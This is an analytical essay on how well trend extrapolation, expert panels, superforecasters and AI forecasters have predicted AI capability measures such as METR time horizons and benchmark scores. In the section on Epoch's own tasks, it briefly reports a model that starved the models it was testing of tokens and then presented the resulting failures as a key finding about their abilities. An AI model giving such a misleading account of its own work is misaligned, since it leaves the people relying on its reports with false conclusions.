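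Enough time has passed to test the rates against outcomes. The first test starts in February 2025, when Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a time horizon of one hour, and ends nine months later with Claude Opus 4.5. A faster recent rate was already available at the start. According to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, METR's first report mentioned that the doubling time since 2024 might have been 3 to 5 months, though only six models supported this. The second test starts with Claude Opus 4.5 and ends with the time horizon of a work week, about 40 hours, reported in November 2026.

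| Rule | Forecast for November 2025 | Forecast for November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 1 hour | 5 hours |
| Long-run rate (doubling every 7 months) | 2.4 hours | 16 hours |
| Recent rate (every 4 months, then every 4.3) | 4.8 hours | 35 hours |
| Reported outcome | 5.3 hours | About 40 hours |

Forecasts that assumed no change were too low by factors of 5 and 8. Forecasts using the long-run rate were too low by a factor of a little over 2 both times, and those using the recent rate came within about 20%. That is a good result for such a simple method, but the two tests are less independent than they look because both benefited from the same acceleration. "About a work week" is also a rough figure, and METR changed its tasks between the start and end of the second test.

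The success of the recent rate also conflicts with Farmer and Lafond's finding that longer histories give better forecasts. The technologies they studied improved at fairly steady rates on average, so older data helped. AI progress sped up after 2023 and has not slowed since, so older data made forecasts less accurate. Nobody could be sure in advance that the higher rate would last. *METR time horizons now 10x year* predicted a slower pace in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning takes up a sizable fraction of spending on computing. No slowdown was visible by November 2026, but the prediction also covers 2027.

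### A forecaster's January estimate and her March correction

*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a more considered forecast. In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who has since joined METR, estimated the longest time horizon any AI system would have at the end of the year. The trend since 2019 implied somewhat less than 20 hours. Because progress might have sped up, she set her median higher, at 24 hours, with a 20th percentile of about 15 and an 80th percentile of about 40.

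In February, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, only two and a half months after Opus 4.5 had reached 5 hours. In early March, Cotra wrote that her forecasts "already feel much too conservative" and guessed that the year-end figure would be over 100 hours, if anyone could still measure it. She had other reasons too. For instance, AI agents had written a C compiler, which would take a person weeks or months, and Opus 4.6 had completed 14 of the 19 longest software tasks at least some of the time.

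Compared with the November figure of about 40 hours, her January median was too low by a factor of 1.7, and her March guess was too high by a factor of at least 2.5. These comparisons are provisional because a newer model could raise the figure before the end of December. So far, extending the 4.3-month doubling time would have given a better forecast than either of hers.

Part of the trouble in March was that the 12-hour measurement for Opus 4.6 was imprecise. METR's 95% confidence interval ran from 5.3 to 66 hours, and Cotra said she did not take the 12 hours literally. Steady growth from 5 hours in November 2025 to 40 hours a year later would have passed through about 8 hours in February, well inside that interval, so the measurement may have been high partly by chance. The Dutch statistics office made a similar mistake when it raised its birth forecasts after births jumped in 2021, and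 births then fell back. A random-walk forecast has the same problem because it starts from the latest value, and any error in that value carries over into every later year.

### Errors that shift the line and errors that tilt it

ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalyzed METR's data in November. METR treats the average time of successful human attempts as exact, although on some tasks few people succeeded and on others nobody did. ErnestScribbler carried the uncertainty in the human times through to the final results. In every variation of the analysis, the doubling time moved by less than 10%, but the time horizons themselves were much less certain:

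- Counting failed human attempts raised them by 28% to 47%.
- A systematic error as large as the differences between people would move them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

The doubling time barely changes because an error that multiplies every time horizon by the same number moves the whole line up or down without changing its slope. An error of a factor of 2.3 is 1.2 doublings, so it would shift the date at which AI systems reach a given time horizon by about four months if the doubling time is 3.6 months, or about eight months if it is 7 months. A tenfold error would shift the date by only 12 to 23 months.

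Errors that differ between short and long tasks are more serious because they change the slope of the trend line. For example, ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR hired stronger people for the harder tasks. If it did, the long tasks would look shorter than they are for a typical expert, recent models' time horizons would be too low, and the true doubling time would be shorter than the published one. METR had also measured human times for only 5 of the 31 longest tasks in its January set, and relied on estimates for the rest.

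Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found another possible source of bias in METR's trend line. METR assumes that a task gets harder for AI in proportion to the logarithm of the time it takes a person. When Fithian dropped this assumption and reanalyzed the results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems, difficulty hardly rose between 2 and 30 minutes and rose steadily elsewhere. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier for AI systems than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed the easier range in the two years between GPT-4, which had a time horizon of about 3.5 minutes, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had one of an hour, so the growth in time horizons over that period probably overstates how much the models improved.

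The measurements are also becoming less reliable as AI systems complete more of the tasks. METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026) reports that correcting one mistake in the calculation lowered recent models' time horizons by up to 20% and had less effect on earlier ones. By May 2026, METR was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. It is also disputed whether time horizons measured on such tasks reflect real work. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) argues that they are far longer than those OpenAI and Google measure on their own internal work.

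### Curves that agree about the past

Even perfect measurements of past progress would not determine the shape of the future curve. METR uses an exponential because it fitted the AI models from 2019 to early 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola did. It does not fit a curve that levels off, because the data show no slowdown from which to estimate the ceiling. In *(Updated) METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, four reasonable statistical models fit the newer data equally well but make very different forecasts.

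The disagreement grows quickly with the time gap. Suppose that one forecaster expects the time horizon to double every 4.3 months, and another expects the same first doubling but each later one to take 10% less time than the one before. Starting from 5 hours, their forecasts are:

| Time gap | Constant doubling time | Each doubling 10% quicker |
|---|---|---|
| 12 months | 35 hours | 43 hours |
| 36 months | About 1,700 hours, or 10 months of full-time work | About 770,000 hours, or nearly 400 years of full-time work |

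After a year, the two forecasts differ by a quarter, which is less than the uncertainty in a single measurement, so data from that year could hardly decide between them. After three years, one forecast is more than 400 times the other. On the second assumption, the time horizon becomes infinite after 43 months (4.3 ÷ 0.1). This is one reason a trend can have a good record over six or twelve months and still be little help in predicting a date five years away.

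### A second series

Epoch AI, a research group, tested how well different curves forecast four measures of AI ability. These were METR's time horizon on a logarithmic scale, a combination of several mathematics benchmarks, WeirdML (a test of programming for machine learning), and Epoch's own Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into a single score. The index is a useful check on METR's series because it does not depend on how long tasks take people.

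Epoch ran a test similar to Farmer and Lafond's. It fitted eight kinds of curve to the models released before a cutoff date, scored each curve's predictions for later models, then moved the cutoff forward by one model and repeated the process. Its main measure was the error on models released in the six months after the cutoff. For the Capabilities Index, the first cutoff was June 2024.

For the index, the time horizon and the mathematics measure, the best forecasts came from fitting one straight line to reasoning models and another to earlier kinds of model. Reasoning models brought a one-time jump in performance, followed by a trend roughly two to three times as steep. Several curves that bend upward did nearly as well, so Epoch could not determine a growth rate. A single straight line was best for WeirdML, which allows only five attempts and no outside tools, conditions that developers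 have not emphasized in recent training. WeirdML also has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, so a change of pace would be hard to detect.

The index makes it less likely that the acceleration was a quirk of METR's tasks. But all three series sped up when developers adopted the same new methods, a common shock, so a forecaster who averaged the three trends in early 2024 would have been too low on all of them. The series also mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a computer can check the answer and reinforcement learning works best, so Epoch warns that other abilities may not have sped up as much.

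### Which findings about lives apply to trends

Simple rules are hard to beat in forecasting AI trends, as they are in predicting individual lives. The Fragile Families teams gained little from thousands of additional variables, and in 2026 a forecaster who knew a great deal about AI did no better than a simple extrapolation of the recent doubling time.

The finding that even the best predictions were poor does not apply to AI trend lines over short periods. The best formula for predicting a child's grades left most of the error, whereas using the recent doubling time reduced a gap of a factor of 8 to a factor of about 1.2. It also beat the assumption of no change, which the Dutch birth forecasts of 2020 failed to do. Births change by a few percent a year, which a pandemic can easily outweigh, while AI time horizons have multiplied each year by much more than their growth rate has varied.

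How quickly this advantage fades depends on σ, which nobody knows well for AI. The figures for doubling times that ryan_greenblatt reported (185 days for 2024 and 135 for 2025) imply growth of 1.4 and 1.9 on the logarithmic scale. Going from 5 hours to 40 in the year to November 2026 adds a third figure, 2.1. The standard deviation of the three is about 0.37, a very small sample. Farmer and Lafond's relation between speed and noise, stretched beyond the fastest technology in their data, gives 0.92 for a doubling time of 7 months. Putting both values into their formula, with m = 3 for the first and m = 6 for the second, gives a typical error, in either direction, of:

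| | One year ahead | Three years ahead |
|---|---|---|
| σ = 0.37, from AI's own recent growth | A factor of 1.5 | A factor of 2.5 |
| σ = 0.92, from other technologies | A factor of 2.7 | A factor of 7 |

With the larger value, a 60% range around the long-run forecast of 16 hours for November 2026 would have run from about 7 to 38 hours. Cotra's range of 15 to 40 hours was proportionally half as wide. Both formulas also assume that the growth process stays the same. If AI systems begin to speed up AI research, for example, the errors could be larger than any in the table.

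## Test expert surveys and forecasting panels against outcomes and simple rules

Ajeya Cotra's forecasts for 2026 did no better than a trend line, but a group might do better than one person. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017), the report on AI Impacts' first survey of AI researchers, gives reasons for doubt. Crude statistical extrapolation beat political experts in a long study, and AI progress may seem even harder to predict because it needs scientific breakthroughs. But the report also notes that long-run progress has been regular in fields such as computer hardware and solar energy, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs, and that pooled predictions usually beat those of a random individual. Group forecasts can now be checked against outcomes from several later contests.

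### What forecasters gain from being right

The AI Impacts surveys are one-off questionnaires for researchers who have published at leading AI conferences. They reach thousands of people, but any payment is the same whether an answer proves right or wrong.

The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which the Forecasting Research Institute ran from June to October 2022, required much more work from its 169 participants. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) describes how participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and subject experts, and finally debated in mixed groups, revising their forecasts along the way. Most spent dozens of hours on it. The organizers promised prizes for accuracy on questions about 2024 and 2030, and on some questions they also rewarded participants for predicting their peers' answers.

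The institute's newer project, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, surveys the same people about once a month for at least three years. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports on the first three rounds, with 339 experts from universities, AI companies and policy organizations, along with superforecasters and members of the public. Salganik and Narayanan are among the paper's authors. Experts earn $2,000 for a full year of surveys and can win prizes for accuracy.

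The prizes depend on *proper scoring rules*, under which people get the best expected score by reporting what they believe. For yes-or-no questions, the panel uses the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if not), so lower is better. Suppose a panelist believes that an event has a 30% chance. Reporting 30% gives an expected score of 0.3 × 0.7² + 0.7 × 0.3² = 0.21. Reporting 10% to sound skeptical, or 50% to sound open-minded, gives 0.25. The incentive to report honestly weakens if only the top few win a prize, because an extreme forecast is then more likely to win.

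Scoring also requires a clear outcome. Murphy and colleagues threw out a question about AI in school lessons because panelists had read it in opposite ways. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that AI systems would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She decided that the forecast had failed, then found the matter more ambiguous than she had assumed (Planned Obsolescence, *Hurtling through 2026*, 2026).

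No scoring rule removes the problem of who agrees to answer. Of the 719 computer scientists on the panel's full list, 61 had completed at least one survey by the time of the first paper. Murphy and colleagues weight the answers so that the group matches their original list in age, experience, employer and other traits. But the people who answered may be more interested in AI forecasting than those who declined, and the weighting can't correct for that.

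### The 2022 tournament, scored in 2025

By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had known outcomes. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports how much probability each group had given to what happened on four AI questions:

| Outcome | Subject experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
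| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad, July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

These four misses are bad, but they are not independent. If the outcomes had been unrelated, the superforecasters' probabilities would have implied about a 3 in 100,000 chance of all four happening. If the outcomes had been as closely linked as those probabilities allow, the chance would have been 2.3%, the smallest of the four probabilities. Rapid improvement in language models drove all four outcomes, so the second calculation is probably nearer the truth. The superforecasters seriously misjudged the pace of that improvement, which made their forecasts worse on every question that depended on it.

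Forecasters overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, against median forecasts of $4.50 from superforecasters and $3.50 from experts. Machines that remove carbon dioxide from the air captured 0.01 million tons that year, while superforecasters expected 0.32 million and experts 0.60 million. Experts were more optimistic than superforecasters in both fields, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate technology. Over all 38 questions, the most and least accurate groups in the tournament were only 0.18 standard deviations apart, a difference that could be due to chance.

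Individual participants did far better than a sample of educated members of the public, who scored 1.82 standard deviations below the tournament's median participant. But the participants did not beat two simple rules, "no change" and "the current trend continues". The institute attributes this to the many questions about unlikely events that did not happen, or about quantities that move slowly. For example, "no change" is a very reliable forecast of whether anyone will use a nuclear weapon next year. It would have done very badly on the AI benchmarks, where scores rose by more than most participants expected. Anyone who forecast even a modest rise on those questions came closer than the rule.

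The median of the participants' forecasts was about one standard deviation more accurate than a typical individual's forecast. It was probably a little more accurate than predicting "no change", though the evidence for this is weak, and it did not beat trend extrapolation. These results support using a forecasting group's median and comparing it with the trend.

The correlations between accuracy on the 38 short-run questions and estimates of various catastrophic risks by 2100 were all close to zero, and none was statistically significant. The organizers therefore could not use short-run accuracy to judge whose views of the distant future to trust, as they had also hoped to do. Someone who forecast benchmarks well in 2022 might be worth consulting about benchmarks in 2027, but so far that record is almost no help in judging which estimate of long-run danger is right.

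### Benchmark contests before and after

Forecasters in an earlier contest also underestimated AI progress. In 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts from Hypermind, a company that pays people for accurate predictions. The forecasters predicted the best score on several benchmarks each June for the next four years. The best system at the time solved about 7% of the problems in MATH, and they expected about 13% by June 2022. The score was 50%. But they overestimated progress on one benchmark, which tests whether image classifiers can withstand deliberately misleading pictures.

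Steinhardt then registered his own forecasts for 2023. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organization RAND, he and the Metaculus crowd were the best calibrated, while the Hypermind forecasts were mostly too low. Part of his advantage came from forecasting after the first year's surprise and one year ahead instead of two. An earlier analysis of a Metaculus tournament, published by the foundation Open Philanthropy, found that forecasters underestimated benchmark progress but overestimated other indicators, such as computing power and numbers of publications.

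A later group did better on benchmarks. At the end of 2024, the website AI Digest invited forecasts for the end of 2025, and 421 people responded. They were mostly early in their careers and had unusually high expectations of AI. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* gives the results:

| Question | Value at the start | Median forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research tasks; a human expert scores 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
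| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath (research-level mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans naming technology as the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

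A "no change" rule would forecast the values in the "value at the start" column, and the median forecast was closer to the outcome on every row except the last. OpenAI's o3 model raised the starting scores for SWE-bench Verified and FrontierMath to 71.7% and 24% while the survey was open, but the median was still closer than the rule on both. The starting figure for revenue was out of date, and $6.4 billion would have been more accurate. Even so, many forecasters expected revenue to double or triple, and it grew nearly fivefold.

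The pattern fits Narayanan and Kapoor's view that technical capabilities are easier to forecast than social effects, but a single year with two questions about the wider world is weak evidence. In the contest, as in the tournament, short-run accuracy had little connection to long-run expectations. People who expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected it later.

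### What the panel expected in 2026

In its round from April 20 to May 11, 2026, the panel forecast METR's 80% time horizon, the task length at which a system succeeds four times out of five. This is much shorter than the 50% horizon. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) gives the median forecasts for the end of the year as 3.4 hours from experts, 3.5 from superforecasters and 3 from the public. On May 8, three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3.1 hours for a preview of Anthropic's Claude Mythos, which was already above the public's median and close to the other two.

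The experts' forecasts for the 80% time horizon are almost certainly too low, since the 50% horizon had reached about a work week by November. Their median was 3.4 hours, which matches the older, slower trend whether or not any of them worked it out that way. This helps to explain the miss. The survey opened about 8.4 months before the end of the year. Starting from 1.5 hours, the long-run doubling time of 7 months gives 3.4 hours by then, while the 4.3 months that METR had published in January gives 5.8 hours. The same doubling times can be applied to both horizons because METR finds that they grow at very similar rates.

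The experts' longer-range forecast was even more cautious, with a median of 2030 for the year the 80% time horizon would reach 8 hours. Going from 3.4 hours to 8 takes about one and a quarter doublings, which at 7 months each would be done by the fall of 2027. A date in 2030 implies more than two years per doubling. Some experts may have had reasons to expect a sharp slowdown. The two medians can also come from different experts, so they may be less consistent with each other than any one expert's answers.

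In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who sits on the panel, compares several of its other forecasts with outcomes. He reports that AI systems reached 94% on FrontierMath by September 2026. In the first round, a year earlier, the median expert had expected 75% by the end of 2030. Todd had forecast 32% for the end of 2026, which he says was more than most panelists expected, but the 421 people in the AI Digest contest had expected 40% by the end of 2025. He did better on the 80% time horizon, where his forecast of 6 hours was close to what the faster trend gives.

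Programming was similar. In late 2025 the median expert expected the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro to be 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. A reader pointed out under the post that the set had only 15 hard problems, so the model had solved five. The 2026 forecast of 14% amounts to about two, and luck matters a good deal in a test that small.

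Scoring a panel partway through the year biases the tally toward underestimates, even if the forecasters themselves have no bias in either direction. An AI system can prove a forecast for the end of 2026 too low as early as May, but nobody can be sure a forecast is too high until December 31. The AI Digest contest avoided this bias by scoring every question at the deadline, and its benchmark forecasts were much more balanced, with one large underestimate, one modest one, one overestimate and two close to exact. But the bias can't explain the result on FrontierMath, where AI systems passed the experts' figure for 2030 more than four years early.

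Between the summer of 2025 and the spring of 2026, superforecasters raised their average forecast of AI's impact by 2040 from 7.50 to 7.89, on a scale where credit cards rate 7 and electricity 8. Experts raised theirs from 7.86 to 8.06. Superforecasters had been more doubtful than experts about AI in 2022, but they now expected the 8-hour mark in 2028, two years earlier than the experts did.

### Why pooling helped here and not with families

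Averaging gained almost nothing in the Fragile Families Challenge, yet the median was clearly better than individuals in the 2022 tournament. A piece of algebra accounts for both results. For any set of forecasts of one number,

squared error of the average forecast = average squared error of the individual forecasts − spread of the forecasts

where the spread is the average squared distance of the forecasts from their own mean. Suppose five people forecast that a time horizon will be 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6 hours. The mean is 4 and the spread is 2.

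| Outcome | Average squared error of individuals | Squared error of the average forecast |
|---|---|---|
| 4.5 hours | 2.25 | 0.25 |
| 8 hours | 18 | 16 |

Pooling the forecasts reduces the error by 2 in both cases. That is nearly all of the error if the outcome falls among the forecasts, but only a small part if every forecast was too low, because pooling doesn't remove the error they share.

The Fragile Families entries differed little from one another, so there was little disagreement for pooling to average out. Human forecasters of AI differ far more. A quarter of the panel's experts gave more than an 81% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, a famous set of mathematical problems. Another quarter gave less than a 30% chance. Across all the questions that let panelists express uncertainty, Murphy and colleagues attribute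 51% of the total variation to disagreement between forecasters and 49% to each forecaster's own uncertainty.

Because forecasters disagree, their median is useful, but it doesn't correct a bias they share. Most groups that forecast AI benchmarks between 2021 and 2025 predicted scores that were too low. Adding more people with the same expectations would not have helped, because the median would have stayed the same. The AI Digest group, whose members expected more from AI, did better, which suggests that who is in a group matters more than its size.

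Raising a panel's median by its usual shortfall may not work, because the shortfall may not be stable. Todd thinks his early forecasts were low because nobody could tell at the start of 2025 whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he chose a rate about halfway between the old trend and the new one. By the end of that year he had corrected for this. Other forecasters have probably done the same, and a reader who then adds the usual shortfall would correct for the same error twice. Cotra's March guess of over 100 hours shows how a forecaster who has just been too low can overshoot.

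### How the wording changes the answer

Survey forecasts about AI, unlike trend lines, are very sensitive to how the question is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports on the 2023 AI Impacts survey, which 2,778 researchers answered. The pooled answers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every possible task by 2047. Asked when all occupations would become fully automatable, the same population gave a 50% chance by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two dates should be close together if respondents had a settled view and took both questions literally, but they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues read the second question as partly about whether employers adopt the machines, which would explain some of the gap. But it asked what machines could do, so respondents who had adoption in mind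 were answering a different question.

Smaller changes to a question also affect the answers, such as whether a survey names a year and asks for the probability or names a probability and asks for the year. Sarma and colleagues report that framing effects like this can move estimates for the same milestone by 10 to 15 years. The 2047 date was 13 years earlier than the date in the survey a year before. News from that year, including the release of ChatGPT, may have changed researchers' estimates, but a change of wording could also produce a shift that large.

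Survey forecasts also depend on analysts' choices. Each respondent supplies three pairs of years and probabilities, and *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that someone must then fit a curve to each person's answers and combine the curves. If one researcher is certain that a milestone will arrive in 2030 and another is certain it will arrive in 2130, averaging their probabilities gives a 50% chance by 2030, while averaging their dates gives 2080. Both calculations are correct, but neither result matches what either researcher believes.

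The panel's first round had a wording problem. It described slow, moderate and rapid progress scenarios for 2030 and asked what percentage of panelists would choose each, at the end of 2030, as the best match for what had happened. The average answer for "rapid", in which AI systems match or surpass the best humans in most fields, was 23%. Murphy and colleagues first reported this as a 23% *chance* of rapid progress.

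A predicted share of votes is not a probability. Consider two panelists who both answer 23%:

- One thinks there is a 23% chance of progress so dramatic that every panelist will call it rapid, and otherwise nobody will.
- The other is sure that progress will be moderate and that 23% of the panel will call it rapid anyway.

The first sees a serious chance of rapid progress and the second sees none. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* records that the institute changed its description of the result after the blogger titotal and others objected. According to the corrected description, the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose the rapid scenario.

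The question asks about a share of votes because "Was progress rapid?" has no official answer, whereas organizers can count votes and pay whoever predicted the count. The share comes close to a probability if nearly everyone will agree when they vote. That looks unlikely here, because readers already disagreed in 2025 about whether the slow scenario had arrived. The panel's questions about measured scores and quantities are safer for anyone who needs a probability.

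### When the forecasters are AI systems

Superforecasters may no longer be the best forecasters available. The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, an ongoing test that scores AI systems on real questions against forecasts superforecasters made in 2024. In the summer of 2026, the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reported that several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters. The best system, from Cassi AI, also outranked the superforecasters' median on questions taken from prediction markets. These results came sooner than forecasters had expected. In a panel round published that February, the median superforecaster thought AI would beat the benchmark by 2028 and the median expert by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026).

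*Not So Fast*, by Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, disputes what the result means. It objects that the human forecasts date from July 2024 and came from people working largely alone, with little chance to update, although superforecasters do better in teams. The institute acknowledges that its adjustment for the age of the human forecasts becomes less reliable over time, and it planned a new round with superforecasters for the fall of 2026. *AI forecasting in 2026* reports that on Metaculus, which uses fresh human forecasts, professionals beat the bots in each of the four quarters from mid-2024 to mid-2025, and their lead was larger at the end than at the start. Those results predate the systems that tied on ForecastBench, and the spring 2026 tournament was much closer.

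Copying is a more serious concern when using AI systems to forecast AI. The forecasts of one earlier model, GPT-4.5, had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it was shown, so it was mostly repeating them. A system that repeats the crowd's forecast also repeats its bias, so adding it to a panel would remove none of the shared error. AI forecasters could still help by cheaply answering thousands of short-run questions, which would let researchers measure calibration in months instead of years. So far, their record consists mostly of questions that resolve quickly, and the longer-range ones are still open.

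## Check that the number measures what the forecast is about

The organizers of a forecasting contest can check whether someone predicted a number correctly, but not whether the number measures what readers care about. Anyone who said in November 2025 that METR's 50% time horizon would be about 40 hours a year later was right. But *Against the METR graph*, an article in the AI newsletter Transformer, says that posts sharing METR's chart usually imply a much larger claim, that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. When METR introduced the measure in 2025, it wrote that AI systems could not reliably do even fairly low-skill computer work, such as remote executive assistance, and that it was "unclear how this corresponds to real-world impact".

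Research on individuals has the same weakness. Courts want to predict crimes, but their tools predict arrests. The grade averages in the Fragile Families data came from teenagers' own reports of their latest marks. If students with poor marks tend to round them up, a model can predict the reported grades well and still overstate how those students are doing. As with arrests, testing on holdout data won't reveal the error.

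This skeptical point applies in full to forecasts of AI. Adding up many cases cancels out individual luck, but a benchmark with 10,000 questions instead of 100 measures the same ability more precisely, whether or not that ability is the one that matters. A gap between the measure and the real quantity does little harm to a trend if the gap stays constant, but with AI there is reason to expect it to change. Most benchmarks need answers that a computer can check, and reinforcement learning works best on tasks with such answers, as Epoch AI pointed out about its own series. Scores can therefore rise faster than the abilities that benchmarks leave out.

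### What an hour on METR's scale is worth

A time horizon expresses an AI system's ability in hours, a familiar unit. This works only if the time a task takes people is a good guide to how hard it is for AI. Nguyen and Fithian tested this in their October 2026 reanalysis of METR's data. They used the record of which of the 26 AI systems had solved which of the 228 tasks to estimate each task's difficulty and each system's ability. They then related difficulty to human time with a spline, a smooth curve that can bend, where METR had used a straight line.

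The curve was nearly flat between 2 and 30 minutes, so a system whose time horizon rises from 4 minutes to 15 may hardly have improved. To check that the bend was real, both methods were fitted to four fifths of the 79 families of related tasks and used to predict the results on the rest. The spline did better on all 12 measures of accuracy. Much of the gain came from systems with time horizons between 2 and 15 minutes.

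The ability estimates don't use hours, yet when Nguyen and Fithian rescaled them, they matched METR's published time horizons almost exactly (R² = 0.996), and more closely than the corrected time horizons did. METR's chart therefore seems to track general ability on its software tasks well, even where the hours are misleading. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute that the growth has been exponential. A forecast that this ability will keep rising is safer than a forecast that AI will soon do "two-month tasks".

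The tasks in the reanalysis stop at around 30 hours, and longer ones, such as those METR added in November 2026, may not follow the same line. If week-long and month-long tasks were about equally hard for AI, the time horizon would jump from a week to a month with little real improvement in the systems. If difficulty rose steeply between those lengths, the time horizon would stall while the systems kept getting better.

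Nguyen and Fithian list five questions to ask of any such scale. The reanalysis tests only two, whether human time predicts difficulty and whether equal steps on the scale mean equal improvements. It assumes favorable answers to the others, which include whether the tasks resemble real ones and whether the human times are accurate. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no valid human time and used an expert's figure instead. Outside software, human time can be a poor predictor of difficulty. METR found little correlation between human time and AI success on video-understanding tasks. Mertens and colleagues, whom Nguyen and Fithian cite, found that human time was a weak predictor across a broad range of economically relevant work.

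### Tasks that need judgment

METR rates its tasks on sixteen factors that make work messy. The average task has 3.2 of these factors and none has more than 8, according to *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026). METR acknowledges that its tasks differ systematically from real work because they have automatic scoring, a clearly defined scope and little outside context.

In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues at METR therefore added work that calls for judgment. In one test, AI systems designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs. The researchers considered none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review. In another test, AI systems graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The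 first result is especially informative because designing evaluations is METR's own job, so its staff can recognize a useful one. AI systems would also need to design evaluations well to take over AI research.

The same models were improving, however. METR described Claude Opus 5.5's evaluation designs as "borderline above the bar", when models a year earlier had been "clearly below the bar". Presumably a design can clear that bar and still not be good enough for METR to use. Two verbal grades a year apart are too few to show a trend, and Matt Putz of METR expects that trends on hard-to-check work will remain difficult to establish. Kapoor welcomed the new tests and was not surprised that models fell short on open-ended tasks.

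METR now states the two kinds of claim separately. In its pre-release review of Claude Mythos 5.2, METR (2026) judged the model a substantial step above the earlier Claude Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks. It based this judgment mainly on one task about training a small language model quickly and on information from Anthropic. METR also thought the model was unlikely to be able to fully automate AI research and development. A reader who saw only the first judgment could easily have assumed that the model probably could.

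### An organization tests AI on its own work

Epoch AI, which publishes the Capabilities Index, has compared benchmark results with its own staff's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) describes tasks that employees do regularly, such as designing graphics and planning research projects. Graders use a list of requirements based on the standards they would apply to a colleague. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch could hand the task over to AI.

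In October the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, each met 65% of the requirements on average. Hong and colleagues count that as failure, since an employee who submitted such work would have to revise it. The unmet requirements can also be the hard ones. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too few tokens, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported those failures as a key finding about the models' abilities. The models did better on clearly defined work, such as programming and data analysis, than on work that required judgment.

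The November round shows most clearly the risk of relying on an index. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that none of six models met the employee standard. Claude Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied at the top of the Capabilities Index, but Fable averaged 82% on Epoch's tasks and Astra 65%. Even a perfect forecast of both index scores would have given no reason to expect that 17-point gap.

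Epoch's tasks are a small sample from one research organization, and its average scores are hard to use as a trend because the set of tasks changes. Once Fable 5.1 could produce an acceptable basic chart on most first tries, Epoch removed that task from the test and partly automated the step. If a test drops tasks as AI masters them, its average score can stay flat while AI takes over more of the work.

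Another test of real work gave a different ranking. The research firm SemiAnalysis worked with 14 data companies to make 206 tasks in eleven fields, including chip design, law, finance and biology. Kan, Megalaa and colleagues (2026) report in *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* that GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, although it was weak at software engineering. They chose the fields where they expect AI to matter most and left out others, such as government and real estate. "Real work", like "intelligence", is therefore not a single quantity, and a forecast has to specify whose work it means.

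### Thirty-three times too long?

The largest reported gap between benchmarks and real work comes from the writer Ramez Naam, who in November 2026 compared benchmark-based time horizons with data that OpenAI and Google had released about AI use inside their own companies. At 80% success, the benchmark-based horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's internal one and 41 times as long as Google's. For *AI 2027*, a scenario of very fast AI progress, the ratios were 111 and 114.

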